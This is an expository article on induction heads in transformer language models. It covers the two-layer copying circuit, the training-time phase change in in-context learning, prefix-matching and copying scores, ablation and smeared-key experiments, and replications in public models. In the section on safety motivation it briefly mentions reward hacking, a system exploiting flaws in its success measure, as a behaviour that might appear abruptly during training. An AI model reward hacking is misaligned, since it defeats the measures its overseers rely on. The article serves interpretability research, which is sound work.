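# Induction heads and in-context learning as a model of how capabilities emerge

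## Attention heads, in-context learning and abrupt emergence

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current word in the text and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Transformers with more than one layer form induction heads during a short window early in training, and in the same window they become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Because researchers can say fairly exactly what induction heads do and when they appear, they are the usual example for asking whether new abilities arrive when identifiable mechanisms form inside a network, and whether someone observing those mechanisms could predict an ability before it appears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability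 (the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings), uses induction heads as a case study for feature extraction, circuits and learning dynamics.

### Next-token prediction and the transformer

Training a language model means running it on text and adjusting its weights, the numbers that define the network, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The loss at position $t$ is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

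$$L_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The loss is 0 if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, about 0.69 nats if it gave a probability of one half, and about 2.3 nats if it gave one tenth. Differences in loss correspond to ratios of probability, so a drop of 0.4 nats means the right token became about one and a half times as probable.

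A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer normally has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. A final step turns the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, proposed a description of how a transformer's layers communicate that most later work on induction heads has adopted. Every position has a running vector, the residual stream, which is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. A layer reads from the stream by a linear projection and writes to it by addition. The stream does no processing itself and serves as a communication channel. What one layer writes stays there unless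 a later layer removes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, while a single attention head often works in only 64 or 128, so different heads can write to different parts of the stream without interfering. The induction circuit depends on this, because it needs a head in an early layer to leave information that a head in a later layer reads.

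Without attention, a transformer could only predict the next token from the current one. Elhage and colleagues analyze the simplest case, a transformer with no layers. At best, it can learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

An attention head does two things, and the mathematics separates them cleanly. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ at the current position and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ at each position up to and including it, and compares them by dot product:

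$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

(Standard implementations also divide the dot product by a constant.) The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. These weights, the attention pattern, determine where the head looks. What it copies from there depends on two other matrices, the value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$$

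The query and key matrices appear only in $A$, and the value and output matrices only outside it. Where a head attends (its QK circuit) can therefore vary independently of what it copies (its OV circuit), so researchers can study the two separately. For example, two heads can attend to the same position and copy different information from it.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

In-context learning is an improvement in a model's predictions that comes from its input text, with no change to its weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), the paper that tied induction heads to in-context learning, separated two ways of measuring it, and much of the later disagreement stems from the difference between them.

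One way is to ask how much context helps in general. Take many ordinary documents, record the average loss at the 50th token and at the 500th, and subtract:

$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Olsson and colleagues formally defined the "in-context learning score" as the average loss at the 500th token minus the average loss at the 50th, so a more negative score is better. If the loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is −0.4 nats. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) flipped the sign, which makes the result 0.4, and recommended the more neutral name "token-loss difference". The choice of the 50th and 500th tokens is somewhat arbitrary, but Olsson and colleagues found that other choices did not change their conclusions.

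The other way is to set the model a task with a few-shot prompt, which shows some solved examples and then an unsolved one. Few-shot accuracy is the share of such prompts that the model completes correctly. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then stops after Egypt. The correct answer, Cairo, appears nowhere in the prompt, so the task is abstractive. In an extractive task, the model can copy the answer from the prompt, as when every example lists three words and then repeats the first. Induction heads copy, so success on an abstractive task is much harder to credit to them.

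The token-loss difference correlates with few-shot ability on average, according to Olsson and colleagues, but it does not reflect most of the gap between large and tiny models. In their data, once a model has formed induction heads, its token-loss difference is roughly 0.4 nats whether it has two layers or 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), even though large models are far better at few-shot tasks. The size of the model makes little difference to this number partly because large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, and an advantage already present at the 50th token cancels out in the subtraction.

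Later experiments separated few-shot accuracy from the token-loss difference. Yin and Steinhardt disabled different sets of attention heads and found that the heads that mattered most for few-shot accuracy were mostly not the ones that mattered most for the token-loss difference. Şahin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model while excluding from the loss every token that a model could predict by copying what followed an earlier matching pair. The token-loss difference got worse over training, but accuracy on abstractive tasks ended at 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for a model trained normally. The excluded tokens made up 31.7% of the training tokens. Ordinary text is very repetitive, which may explain why the token-loss difference depends so heavily on copying. A claim that in-context learning appears at some point in training therefore means little unless it specifies the measure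 used.

### Three things called emergence

"Emergence" has the same trouble, with at least three observations behind the one word.

The best-known kind of emergence concerns model size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Each point on their plots is a separate model. The standard example is three-digit addition, for which Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite accuracies of 1% at six billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Wei and colleagues place the jump for GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, where performance first rises clearly above chance, although most of the increase in these figures comes after that. They also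 note that better training data may lower the threshold. Researchers disagree about how much such jumps reflect the models and how much they reflect the scoring method.

A jump can also happen within one training run, where the model's size stays fixed and the horizontal axis is the amount of text it has processed. The formation of induction heads is a jump of this kind. Olsson and colleagues compared it to "grokking", in which a small network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training examples. They called it a phase change, perhaps like ice melting, but the comparison is loose and implies no formal theory from physics.

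The same model trained on the same data may acquire an ability in some runs and not in others, depending only on the seed, the number that fixes the run's random choices. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, those that generalised and those that failed. They found something similar in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They randomly reset the top of the model 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture with 10% multiple-choice questions. One group of runs had not learned the answer format and scored near 0%, while the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing.

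Most plots of ability against model size use one run per size. Such a plot can show a sudden jump even if the chance of success rises gradually, because one model happened to land in the failing cluster and the next in the successful one. Zhao and colleagues could produce either a smooth curve or an abrupt one for the same task by choosing different seeds.

Induction heads emerge sharply during training but hardly at all with model size. One-layer models never form them, every deeper model that Olsson and colleagues examined does, and the resulting gain in token-loss difference is about the same in all the deeper models. There is also little sign that the timing depends on the random seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared language models trained from different seeds and found that, across sizes and seeds, the models began to give non-random answers on standard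 tests around step 1,000 of training. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form close to that point, but the match in timing does not show that the heads caused the improvement. Even a complete account of induction heads would therefore explain a jump during training, and it would take a further argument to explain why a 175-billion-parameter model can add and a six-billion-parameter one cannot.

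Complexity scientists would object to all three uses. For Krakauer and colleagues, emergence means that a system has reorganised so that a simpler, higher-level description now predicts its behaviour, and this need not happen suddenly. They would reserve the word for cases where success on a task goes together with new, simplified representations inside the network. By that standard, a benchmark curve alone cannot establish emergence, and researchers also have to examine the network's representations.

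### Looking inside a training run

The basic tool is ablation, which means disabling a component and measuring what gets worse. Olsson and colleagues compare it to a genetic knockout experiment, in which a biologist removes a gene to learn what it did. They set a head's contribution to zero, while Yin and Steinhardt mostly replaced it with the head's average output, which disturbs the rest of the network less. Results from either method need careful interpretation. For example, Olsson and colleagues found that ablating most heads other than induction heads seemed to increase in-context learning. They explain that the damage made the model worse at ordinary prediction, so there were more tokens whose predictions context could improve.

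Activation patching inserts activations, the intermediate vectors that a model computes, from one run or checkpoint into another to test their effects. Yin and Steinhardt, for instance, averaged a head's output over prompts with correct examples, then inserted the average into the model's run on prompts whose example answers they had shuffled. If this makes the right answer more probable, the head's output carries information about the task.

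A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in training. Researchers can apply the same measurements to a series of checkpoints to see how the model changes. Companies rarely publish theirs, so much of this work relies on *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a public suite of 16 models built for this purpose. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size was trained once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. All models trained on the same version processed the same data in the same order. Every model has 154 checkpoints, and each training step covers about 2.1 million tokens. Van der Wal and colleagues later added 45 runs with new seeds, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

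The suite has few checkpoints around the stage when induction heads form. Its early checkpoints are at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the next are at 1,000 and 2,000, so an event that takes a few hundred steps can fall largely between two of them. Şahin and colleagues, who trained their own models on the Pythia recipe, saved a checkpoint every 100 steps.

### The safety motivation

Olsson and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, had practical reasons to care about a copying mechanism. Neural networks sometimes acquire abilities abruptly, such as multi-digit addition, and a harmful behaviour might appear in the same way, leaving little time to prepare. They pointed to reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in the measure of its success, as a safety problem that can appear in such a phase change. In-context learning also worried them because the text in a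 model's input can change its behaviour even after training, which makes that behaviour harder to predict after a long context.

The researchers hoped that studying one phase change closely might teach them about others. Induction heads are an unusually favourable case, however, because their formation produces a visible bump in the overall training loss. The researchers note that the emergence of arithmetic would be microscopic on the same curve. A dangerous ability could easily be as hard to see.

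"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" compares the study of neural networks to physics before statistical mechanics. Scaling laws, the smooth formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power, correspond to thermodynamics, and the study of circuits corresponds to the study of individual particles. The induction phase change was the first phenomenon the researchers knew of that was visible at both levels. They suggested that it might serve as a "Rosetta stone" linking mechanistic interpretability, learning dynamics and scaling laws, because it occurs in small models, takes up a small part of training, and comes with a capability that people already cared about.

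## The induction circuit, step by step

Researchers write an induction head's rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B], where A and B can be any tokens. Elhage and colleagues found these heads in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs, and worked out the mechanism from the weights. An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, and the two form the induction circuit.

### One repeated name

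Given the text "Mrs Dursley was thin. Mrs", the induction circuit favours "Dursley" as the next token. A model that relied only on which tokens tend to follow "Mrs" would spread its prediction over many surnames. For simplicity, this example treats each word and the full stop as one token, although real tokenizers often split a name like Dursley into several.

In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. Write $e$ for a token's original vector and $P$ for the product $W_O W_V$ of the previous-token head. Ignoring the other heads, the residual stream at position 2 is now

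$$x_2 = e(\text{Dursley}) + P\,e(\text{Mrs})$$

The same thing happens at every position:

| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Match for "Mrs"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | nothing (start of text) | no |
| 2 | Dursley | preceded by "Mrs" | yes |
| 3 | was | preceded by "Dursley" | no |
| 4 | thin | preceded by "was" | no |
| 5 | . | preceded by "thin" | no |
| 6 | Mrs | preceded by "." | no |

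In the later layer, the induction head computes a query from the "Mrs" at position 6 and compares it with the key at each position. Its key matrix reads the information that the previous-token head added, so the score for position 2 contains the term

$$e(\text{Mrs})^\top \left(W_Q^\top W_K P\right) e(\text{Mrs})$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to the induction head. Training has shaped the matrix in brackets so that this term is large when the tokens on its two sides are the same. If the score at position 2 is 5 higher than at the other five positions, the softmax gives position 2 about 97% of the attention. The first "Mrs" gets almost none, because the score depends on what came before a token and hardly at all on the token itself.

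The induction head then copies the identity of the token it attends to. Its output at position 6 raises the logit of "Dursley", the raw score that the model's final softmax converts into a probability. Because the QK and OV circuits are separate, the word "Dursley" can determine the head's output while having almost no effect on where the head attends.

If the text contains no earlier "Mrs", the head attends to the first token, a special start marker in these models, and adds almost nothing to the prediction. If "Dursley" does come next, the same process matches position 3 and promotes "was", so the circuit can repeat whole passages. If "Potter" comes next instead, the head has raised the probability of the wrong word.

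### Why one attention layer is not enough

Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition because the later head computes its keys from an earlier head's output. Q-composition is the same for queries, and V-composition for values. K- and Q-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves. In the two-layer model they analyzed, the main link was K-composition with one previous-token head. They later corrected a software error that had hidden some of the other links, and found that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

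In a one-layer model the keys come straight from the original token vectors, so the attention score between two positions can depend on the two tokens there, and perhaps on the distance between them, but not on the token before the attended one. The model can still learn to attend from "Mrs" to anything that looks like a surname and copy it. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in one such model did a good deal of this kind of copying. But such a head would be as likely to favour a "Potter" elsewhere in the text as "Dursley", and it relies on learned statistics about which words plausibly follow which. These statistics also interfere with one another, so a single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

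Could many heads in one layer get round the problem together? Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that they can do so only if the model grows with the length of the text. Their version of the task asks for the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one. For a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision, solving it on texts of length $n$ requires

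$$hmp = \Omega(n)$$

which means that the product must grow at least in proportion to $n$. The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice holds $k$ bits, Bob holds the number of the one bit he needs, and Alice may send a single message without knowing that number. She cannot do better than send $k$ bits. Now put Alice's bits at every second position of a text, let Bob place a question mark just before the bit he needs, and end the text with another question mark. The correct induction answer is Bob's bit. But the output of a one-layer head is a weighted average over positions, so Alice can add up her share of it in advance and send Bob only the totals. That takes a number of bits proportional to $hmp$. If $hmp$ were too small, Alice would have beaten the limit of $k$ bits.

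Two layers need only a constant number of heads and dimensions, with precision that grows as the logarithm of $n$. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives an explicit multi-layer construction.

The theorem concerns growth, and it does not rule out one-layer models of ordinary size. The small models that Olsson and colleagues trained had 12 heads per layer, 768 dimensions and a context of 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits of precision, $hmp$ is about 147,000, comfortably more than the context length. The limit on what a key can contain is therefore the better explanation of why their one-layer models never formed induction heads. Olsson and colleagues also designed an architecture that removes this limit directly, by blending each key with the one before it:

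$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. With this change, even a one-layer model can express an induction head. Ordinary one-layer models lack a key that depends on the preceding token, and a second layer usually provides one.

### A positional route in GPT-2

GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, adds a vector for each token's position to the residual stream, which makes another circuit possible. Olsson and colleagues reported evidence that GPT-2 uses this circuit. In the example, an earlier head attends from the second "Mrs" back to the first and copies the first one's position, 1, into the residual stream at position 6. The induction head shifts the copied position forward by one to form its query, which then matches the key at position 2. The head attends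 to "Dursley" as before, but through Q-composition and without a previous-token head.

Models that keep positional information out of the residual stream cannot use this route. These include the models Olsson and colleagues trained and models with rotary attention, a popular method that applies position only when a head compares queries with keys. The component to look for when trying to spot an induction head before it forms therefore depends on the architecture.

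### The prefix-matching score

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does, because different circuits can produce the same behaviour and weights are hard to interpret in models with MLPs. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

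Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give a compact formula for prefix matching. Take a random sequence of $n$ tokens, usually 50, and repeat it once. If $A_{i,j}$ is the attention a head pays from position $i$ to position $j$, its score is

$$\text{PS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\;i-(n-1)}$$

With $n = 50$, the token at position 51 is the same as the one at position 1, so an induction head should attend from 51 to 2. The score is 1 if the head always puts all its attention on the right token, and a little over 0.01 if it spreads its attention evenly. Olsson and colleagues instead repeated 25 random tokens four times, so their scores are not exactly comparable with those from the formula.

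The test uses random tokens to rule out guesses based on which tokens usually follow others. In ordinary prose, a head could attend to "Dursley" because surnames tend to follow "Mrs", which is what the copying heads in one-layer models do. In a random sequence, no token is a more plausible successor than any other, so the head can predict what comes next only from the earlier repetition. The test also shows that the rule works on text quite unlike the training data.

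Olsson and colleagues measure what the head writes, which the prefix-matching score does not measure, with a copying score. They compute it from the head's direct effect on the logits, excluding effects that pass through later layers. The score runs from −1, if the head raises only the logits of other tokens, to 1, if it raises only the logit of the token it attends to.

### How well the simple circuit describes real heads

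The two-head account describes the previous-token head almost exactly and the induction head less accurately. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested it in two-layer attention-only models, in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. He replaced each head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much this avoided of the increase in loss caused by removing the head. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token avoided 99% of the increase. For the induction head, attending to exact one-token matches, and to the first token otherwise, avoided about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens in a row avoided another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's usefulness therefore came from something other than these matches, even in a tiny model.

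Longer matches seem to matter in larger models too. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) distinguishes induction heads that specialise in long repeated prefixes from those that specialise in short ones. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that in Mistral-7B, which has about seven billion parameters, tokens after a two-token match draw more than twice as much attention as tokens after a one-token match. The classic one-token route accounts for under 2% of the attention on prose, though that small share could still have a large effect on predictions.

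A circuit similar to the original also exists in a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how the model continues a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later stops at "Aunt". They split the model's activations into features, which each tend to have a recognisable meaning, and looked for the pairs of features that produced the attention. Earlier heads carry information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", marking it as the name of an aunt. Later heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", partly because of that mark, and copy the name. When they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and gave generic aunt names instead.

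That intervention is good evidence that the match causes the copying, at least on this prompt. It involved roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, far more than a single pair, and the heads combined several matching rules. In a version with "Aunt Mary Sue", one rule matched "Mary" with the token that had followed "Mary", while another independently matched names of aunts and uncles.

### Matching similar things

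The same circuit could work when an earlier token is similar to the current one but not identical. Olsson and colleagues write this looser version as [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B. For example, if a model represents an English word and its French translation by similar vectors, a key built from one can match a query built from the other.

They looked for such behaviour in a 13-billion-parameter model and presented three heads, all of which also pass the test on random tokens:

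| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The literal head repeated names and sentences from the opening of a Harry Potter novel. Olsson and colleagues gave the translation head the same sentence in English, then French, then German. At each point, the head attended roughly to the word in an earlier version whose meaning should come next, so its attention moved back and forth where the word order differed. It often did not directly raise the logit of the correct translation, which fits its low copying score. The researchers guess that later layers complete the translation.

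A small invented classification task tested the pattern-matching head. Each line named a month or a colour, then an animal or a fruit, followed by a label: 0 for month and animal, 1 for month and fruit, 2 for colour and animal, 3 for colour and fruit. After "January bird", the head attended mainly to the line with "April fish", which has the same label, rather than "grey bird", which shares a word but has a different label. Across similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to correct positions. The four kinds of line were about equally common, so attention spread evenly over the earlier labels would have put about 25% there.

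*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) examines one such head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which responds to rhyme. At "gleam", it attends to the line break that followed "dream" and promotes another line break. Its query and key match on the vowel sound, but its output is ordinary copying. The paper also reports heads that match antonyms, translations and kinship terms such as aunt and uncle. Less closely related heads include those in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) that attend to the end of the next word, and the "symbolic induction heads" of *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025).

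The three heads from 2022 show that a head which copies random tokens can also do something more abstract, but not how much of in-context learning works this way. Olsson and colleagues picked them as illustrations and ran no ablations on models of this size, so nobody knows from these examples how much worse the model would translate or classify without them. The researchers also could not yet trace the looser mechanism through the weights of a large model. Luger and colleagues found that heads seldom behave across ordinary text as a narrow test would suggest, so a high score on random tokens is a poor guide to a head's wider role.

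A head can match abstractly without helping to produce an answer that is absent from the prompt. The pattern-matching head and the rhyming head both promote something already in the prompt, a label in the first case and a line break in the second. Of the three heads from 2022, only the translation head helps to produce words that the prompt does not contain, as an abstractive task requires, and it has the weakest copying score of the three.

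## The phase change in which induction heads form

Researchers can read the induction circuit from the weights of a very small model, but in 2022 they could not do this for large models with MLPs. Olsson and colleagues therefore gathered indirect evidence by following 34 transformers through training and disabling individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. They hypothesized that induction heads, including ones that match similar rather than identical tokens, perform most of the in-context learning in transformers of any size. They measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference, which later work found to reflect mostly copying.

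Most of the models were small, with one to six layers, and trained on about 10 billion tokens. Some had MLPs and some had only attention layers. The researchers saved 200 checkpoints of each, roughly one every 50 million tokens. Six full-scale models had 4 to 40 layers and 13 million to 13 billion parameters, but only 14 or 15 checkpoints each.

### What changes in the window

In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference is under 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It reaches roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion tokens and stays there. For the small models alone, the researchers put the change a little earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. In a large model, the change takes up perhaps 1–2% of training. The researchers estimate that over 75% of the final difference arises during this period, though their rounded figures show only that the share is at least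 a little over 60%.

Before the phase change, predictions largely stop improving around the 50th token of a text, but afterwards they keep improving well past it. Prefix-matching scores jump at the same time, as some heads begin to act like induction heads by attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

The training loss curve also has a bump here. Loss normally falls more and more slowly during training, but here it briefly falls faster, and the researchers saw this at no other point. The curve averages the loss over many thousands of tokens, so the change must have affected a good share of them.

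To look at behaviour more broadly, the researchers recorded every checkpoint's loss on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different text. They treated each checkpoint's losses as a point in a 10,000-dimensional space, then projected the points onto the two directions with the most variation. A model's path through the resulting plane turns sharply during the window.

One-layer models, which never form induction heads, show none of this.

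The researchers also compared predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter novel before and after the phase change. Most of the differences involved repeated text. The models became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". This error is stronger evidence of copying, because almost any improvement in a model might help it with "Dursley", but a copying rule would also make "Potter" less likely. The comparison covers only one passage, and the researchers presented it as an anecdote.

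### Coincidence and common causes

Two abrupt changes are very unlikely to coincide in dozens of models by chance. But the coincidence does not establish that induction heads cause the gain in token-loss difference, because something else could cause both. Olsson and colleagues suggest one candidate, which is that a model may be learning at this point to make later layers use what earlier layers have written. Induction heads need that ability, and so would any other mechanism built from several heads. A large model has many more heads available for such mechanisms, so above some size they might together contribute more than induction heads do.

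Timing is also much less certain for the large models. Their checkpoints come at doubling intervals, so only about one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and two changes a billion tokens apart could look simultaneous. The small models have about 40 checkpoints between 1 and 3 billion tokens, so the evidence that the changes happen together is far more convincing for them.

All models trained on the same dataset saw the same texts in the same order, so a peculiarity of the data at that point might explain why models of different sizes changed at the same time. As a partial check, the researchers trained another set of small models on internet books alone and observed the same phase change. They trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the timing varies between random seeds.

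"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports finding no scheduled change in the training settings that might have triggered the transition. But the small models' learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, was still rising over the first 1.5 billion tokens, a period that overlaps with their phase change. The schedule cannot be the whole explanation, because one-layer models trained in the same way show no phase change, but it might still influence when the change happens. Weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, was reduced at about 5 billion tokens, too late to affect the small models' phase change.

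### Moving the phase change with smeared keys

A stronger test is to make induction heads easier to form and see whether in-context learning changes too. Olsson and colleagues did this with an architecture they call "smeared keys", which blends each token's key with the preceding token's key. Each head learns a number $\sigma(\alpha)$, the share of the blend that comes from the token's own key. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is 1, the head is ordinary. If it is close to 0, the key at "Dursley" is almost entirely the key of the preceding "Mrs", so a later "Mrs" can attend to "Dursley" without help from an earlier layer.

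If induction heads are the main mechanism, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and a deeper model might do so earlier than usual. If they are only one of several important mechanisms, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. Olsson and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer models with smeared keys, each alongside an ordinary model trained the same way. The one-layer model with smeared keys acquired the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and the two-layer model acquired it earlier than the ordinary two-layer model.

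Barez and colleagues regard this as a kind of evidence that studying a finished model cannot provide, because the experiment intervenes on how the circuit forms. However, the intervention is not very precise, because smeared keys give every head access to the preceding token for any purpose, of which induction is only the most obvious. The result shows that lack of this access held one-layer models back. It does not show what else a 40-layer model might learn in the same window. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and rated the experiment as medium evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones.

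### Removing heads

The most direct evidence comes from ablation. At every checkpoint of each small model, Olsson and colleagues disabled one head at a time and measured the loss again on 10,000 texts.

The ablation requires two runs of the model. The first records where every head attends. The second sets one head's output to zero and forces all the other heads to attend as they did in the first run. This removes the information that the head passes on, but not its influence on where later heads attend. The ablation therefore misses most of what a previous-token head contributes to induction, because that head contributes mainly by affecting where the induction head attends.

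In the small attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of the token-loss difference from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The researchers also compared each ablation's effect on the 10,000 token losses with how those losses had shifted during the phase change. Removing an induction head moved the model's predictions back towards what they had been before the phase change.

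The researchers could not explain two exceptions. Late in training, the six-layer attention-only model developed a head that was not an induction head, yet removing it also seemed to reverse the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the token-loss difference from removing the others.

Ablation is easiest to interpret in models without MLPs. Apart from a rescaling, the logits of an attention-only model are the sum of contributions from its heads and a term that depends only on the current token. That term cannot use context, so all in-context learning must come from the heads, whose contributions are nearly additive. In a model with MLPs, the heads' contributions are not additive. Removing a head can disturb a neuron that depends on the head's usual output, which makes the head look more important than it is. Or an MLP may need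 only one of two heads, so neither looks important when researchers remove them one at a time.

The researchers did not run these ablations on the full-scale models. They estimated that the compute needed for a full set grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33, because a larger model has more heads and each ablation takes longer. A model 1,000 times as large would need about 10,000 times as much compute.

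Yin and Steinhardt later filled some of this gap by removing many heads at once from public models of up to seven billion parameters. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads harmed the token-loss difference more than removing the heads that mattered most for few-shot accuracy, although the two effects became closer as models grew. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind did not do noticeably more harm than removing heads at random. This result fits poorly with the 2022 results for small models with MLPs, but the methods differ. Yin and Steinhardt left in place the heads that ranked near the top both as induction heads and for few-shot accuracy, and these may have included some of the most useful induction heads.

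Barez and colleagues point out that even a clean ablation of a head in a finished model can show only that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. The 2022 ablations partly address this limitation because they cover the whole of training, and their effect begins when the phase change does.

### From small models to large ones

For large models, the evidence is based on resemblance. The heads that translated and classified text in a 13-billion-parameter model make it plausible that induction heads do more than copy, and Olsson and colleagues claimed no more than that for these examples.

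They also argued from how induction heads work. An induction head is like a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the stored case most like the present one and predicts the same outcome. Such a method improves as it gets more cases, so a model with induction heads should predict better later in a text. The argument is stronger for two-layer attention-only models, where simple copying heads are the only other candidate for explaining the large gain. One-layer models have copying heads too, but don't show that gain. For bigger models, the argument shows that induction heads must help to some extent, but not how much.

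The researchers' last argument was continuity across model sizes. Every model with more than one layer goes through the phase change, forms induction heads and ends with about the same token-loss difference. If some other mechanism took over in large models, one might expect a visible break at some size, and they found none. They made this argument cautiously because large models often behave very differently from small ones. The token-loss difference also barely changes with model size, so a new mechanism would not show up in it.

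Taking all the arguments together, they graded their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The bottom-right cell, the one that matters for modern language models, has the weakest support. Its "Medium" rating seems generous because the correlation relies on about one checkpoint inside the window, and the researchers thought it a serious possibility that other mechanisms were forming at the same time.

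### Why the score barely changes

The early lead of large models helps explain why size makes so little difference to the score. But the score is also about the same in a model that has just gone through the phase change and one that has trained much longer. Olsson and colleagues checked whether their choice of positions caused these similarities by comparing the loss at the last token of the context, the 8,192nd, with the loss at many earlier ones. The differences between models remained small. Around the 100th token, small models improved slightly faster than large ones, perhaps because they were picking up easy information that the large models already had.

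Models can improve a good deal while their in-context learning score stays the same. Suppose a small model's loss falls from 3.4 nats at the 50th token to 3.0 at the 500th, while a large model's falls from 2.4 to 2.0. Both score 0.4. The small model's uncertainty has dropped from the equivalent of about 30 equally likely options to 20, and the large model's from about 11 to 7. The large model had already used the easier clues, so its further improvement probably required subtler ones.

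The same applies within a single training run. The loss at the 50th token continues to fall after the phase change, so the loss at the 500th must fall by the same amount to keep the difference constant. Additional mechanisms may contribute to this later improvement. The researchers could not explain why the two losses should fall by such similar amounts. They considered the case for induction heads stronger at the end of the phase change than at the end of training, by which time much might have changed without affecting the score.

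"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports another unexplained regularity. Before the phase change, the loss falls faster in large models than in small ones, relative to the logarithm of the number of training tokens. Afterwards, it falls faster in small models.

### Replications in public models

Other researchers have found induction heads in many models that Anthropic did not train. Tom Lieberum identified likely ones in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo in a comment published with the 2022 paper. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads have a prefix-matching score of at least 0.3 and some reach 0.98, according to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024). Using a stricter test, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) counts between 3 and 11 induction heads in each of five models, the largest of which uses about a billion parameters per token.

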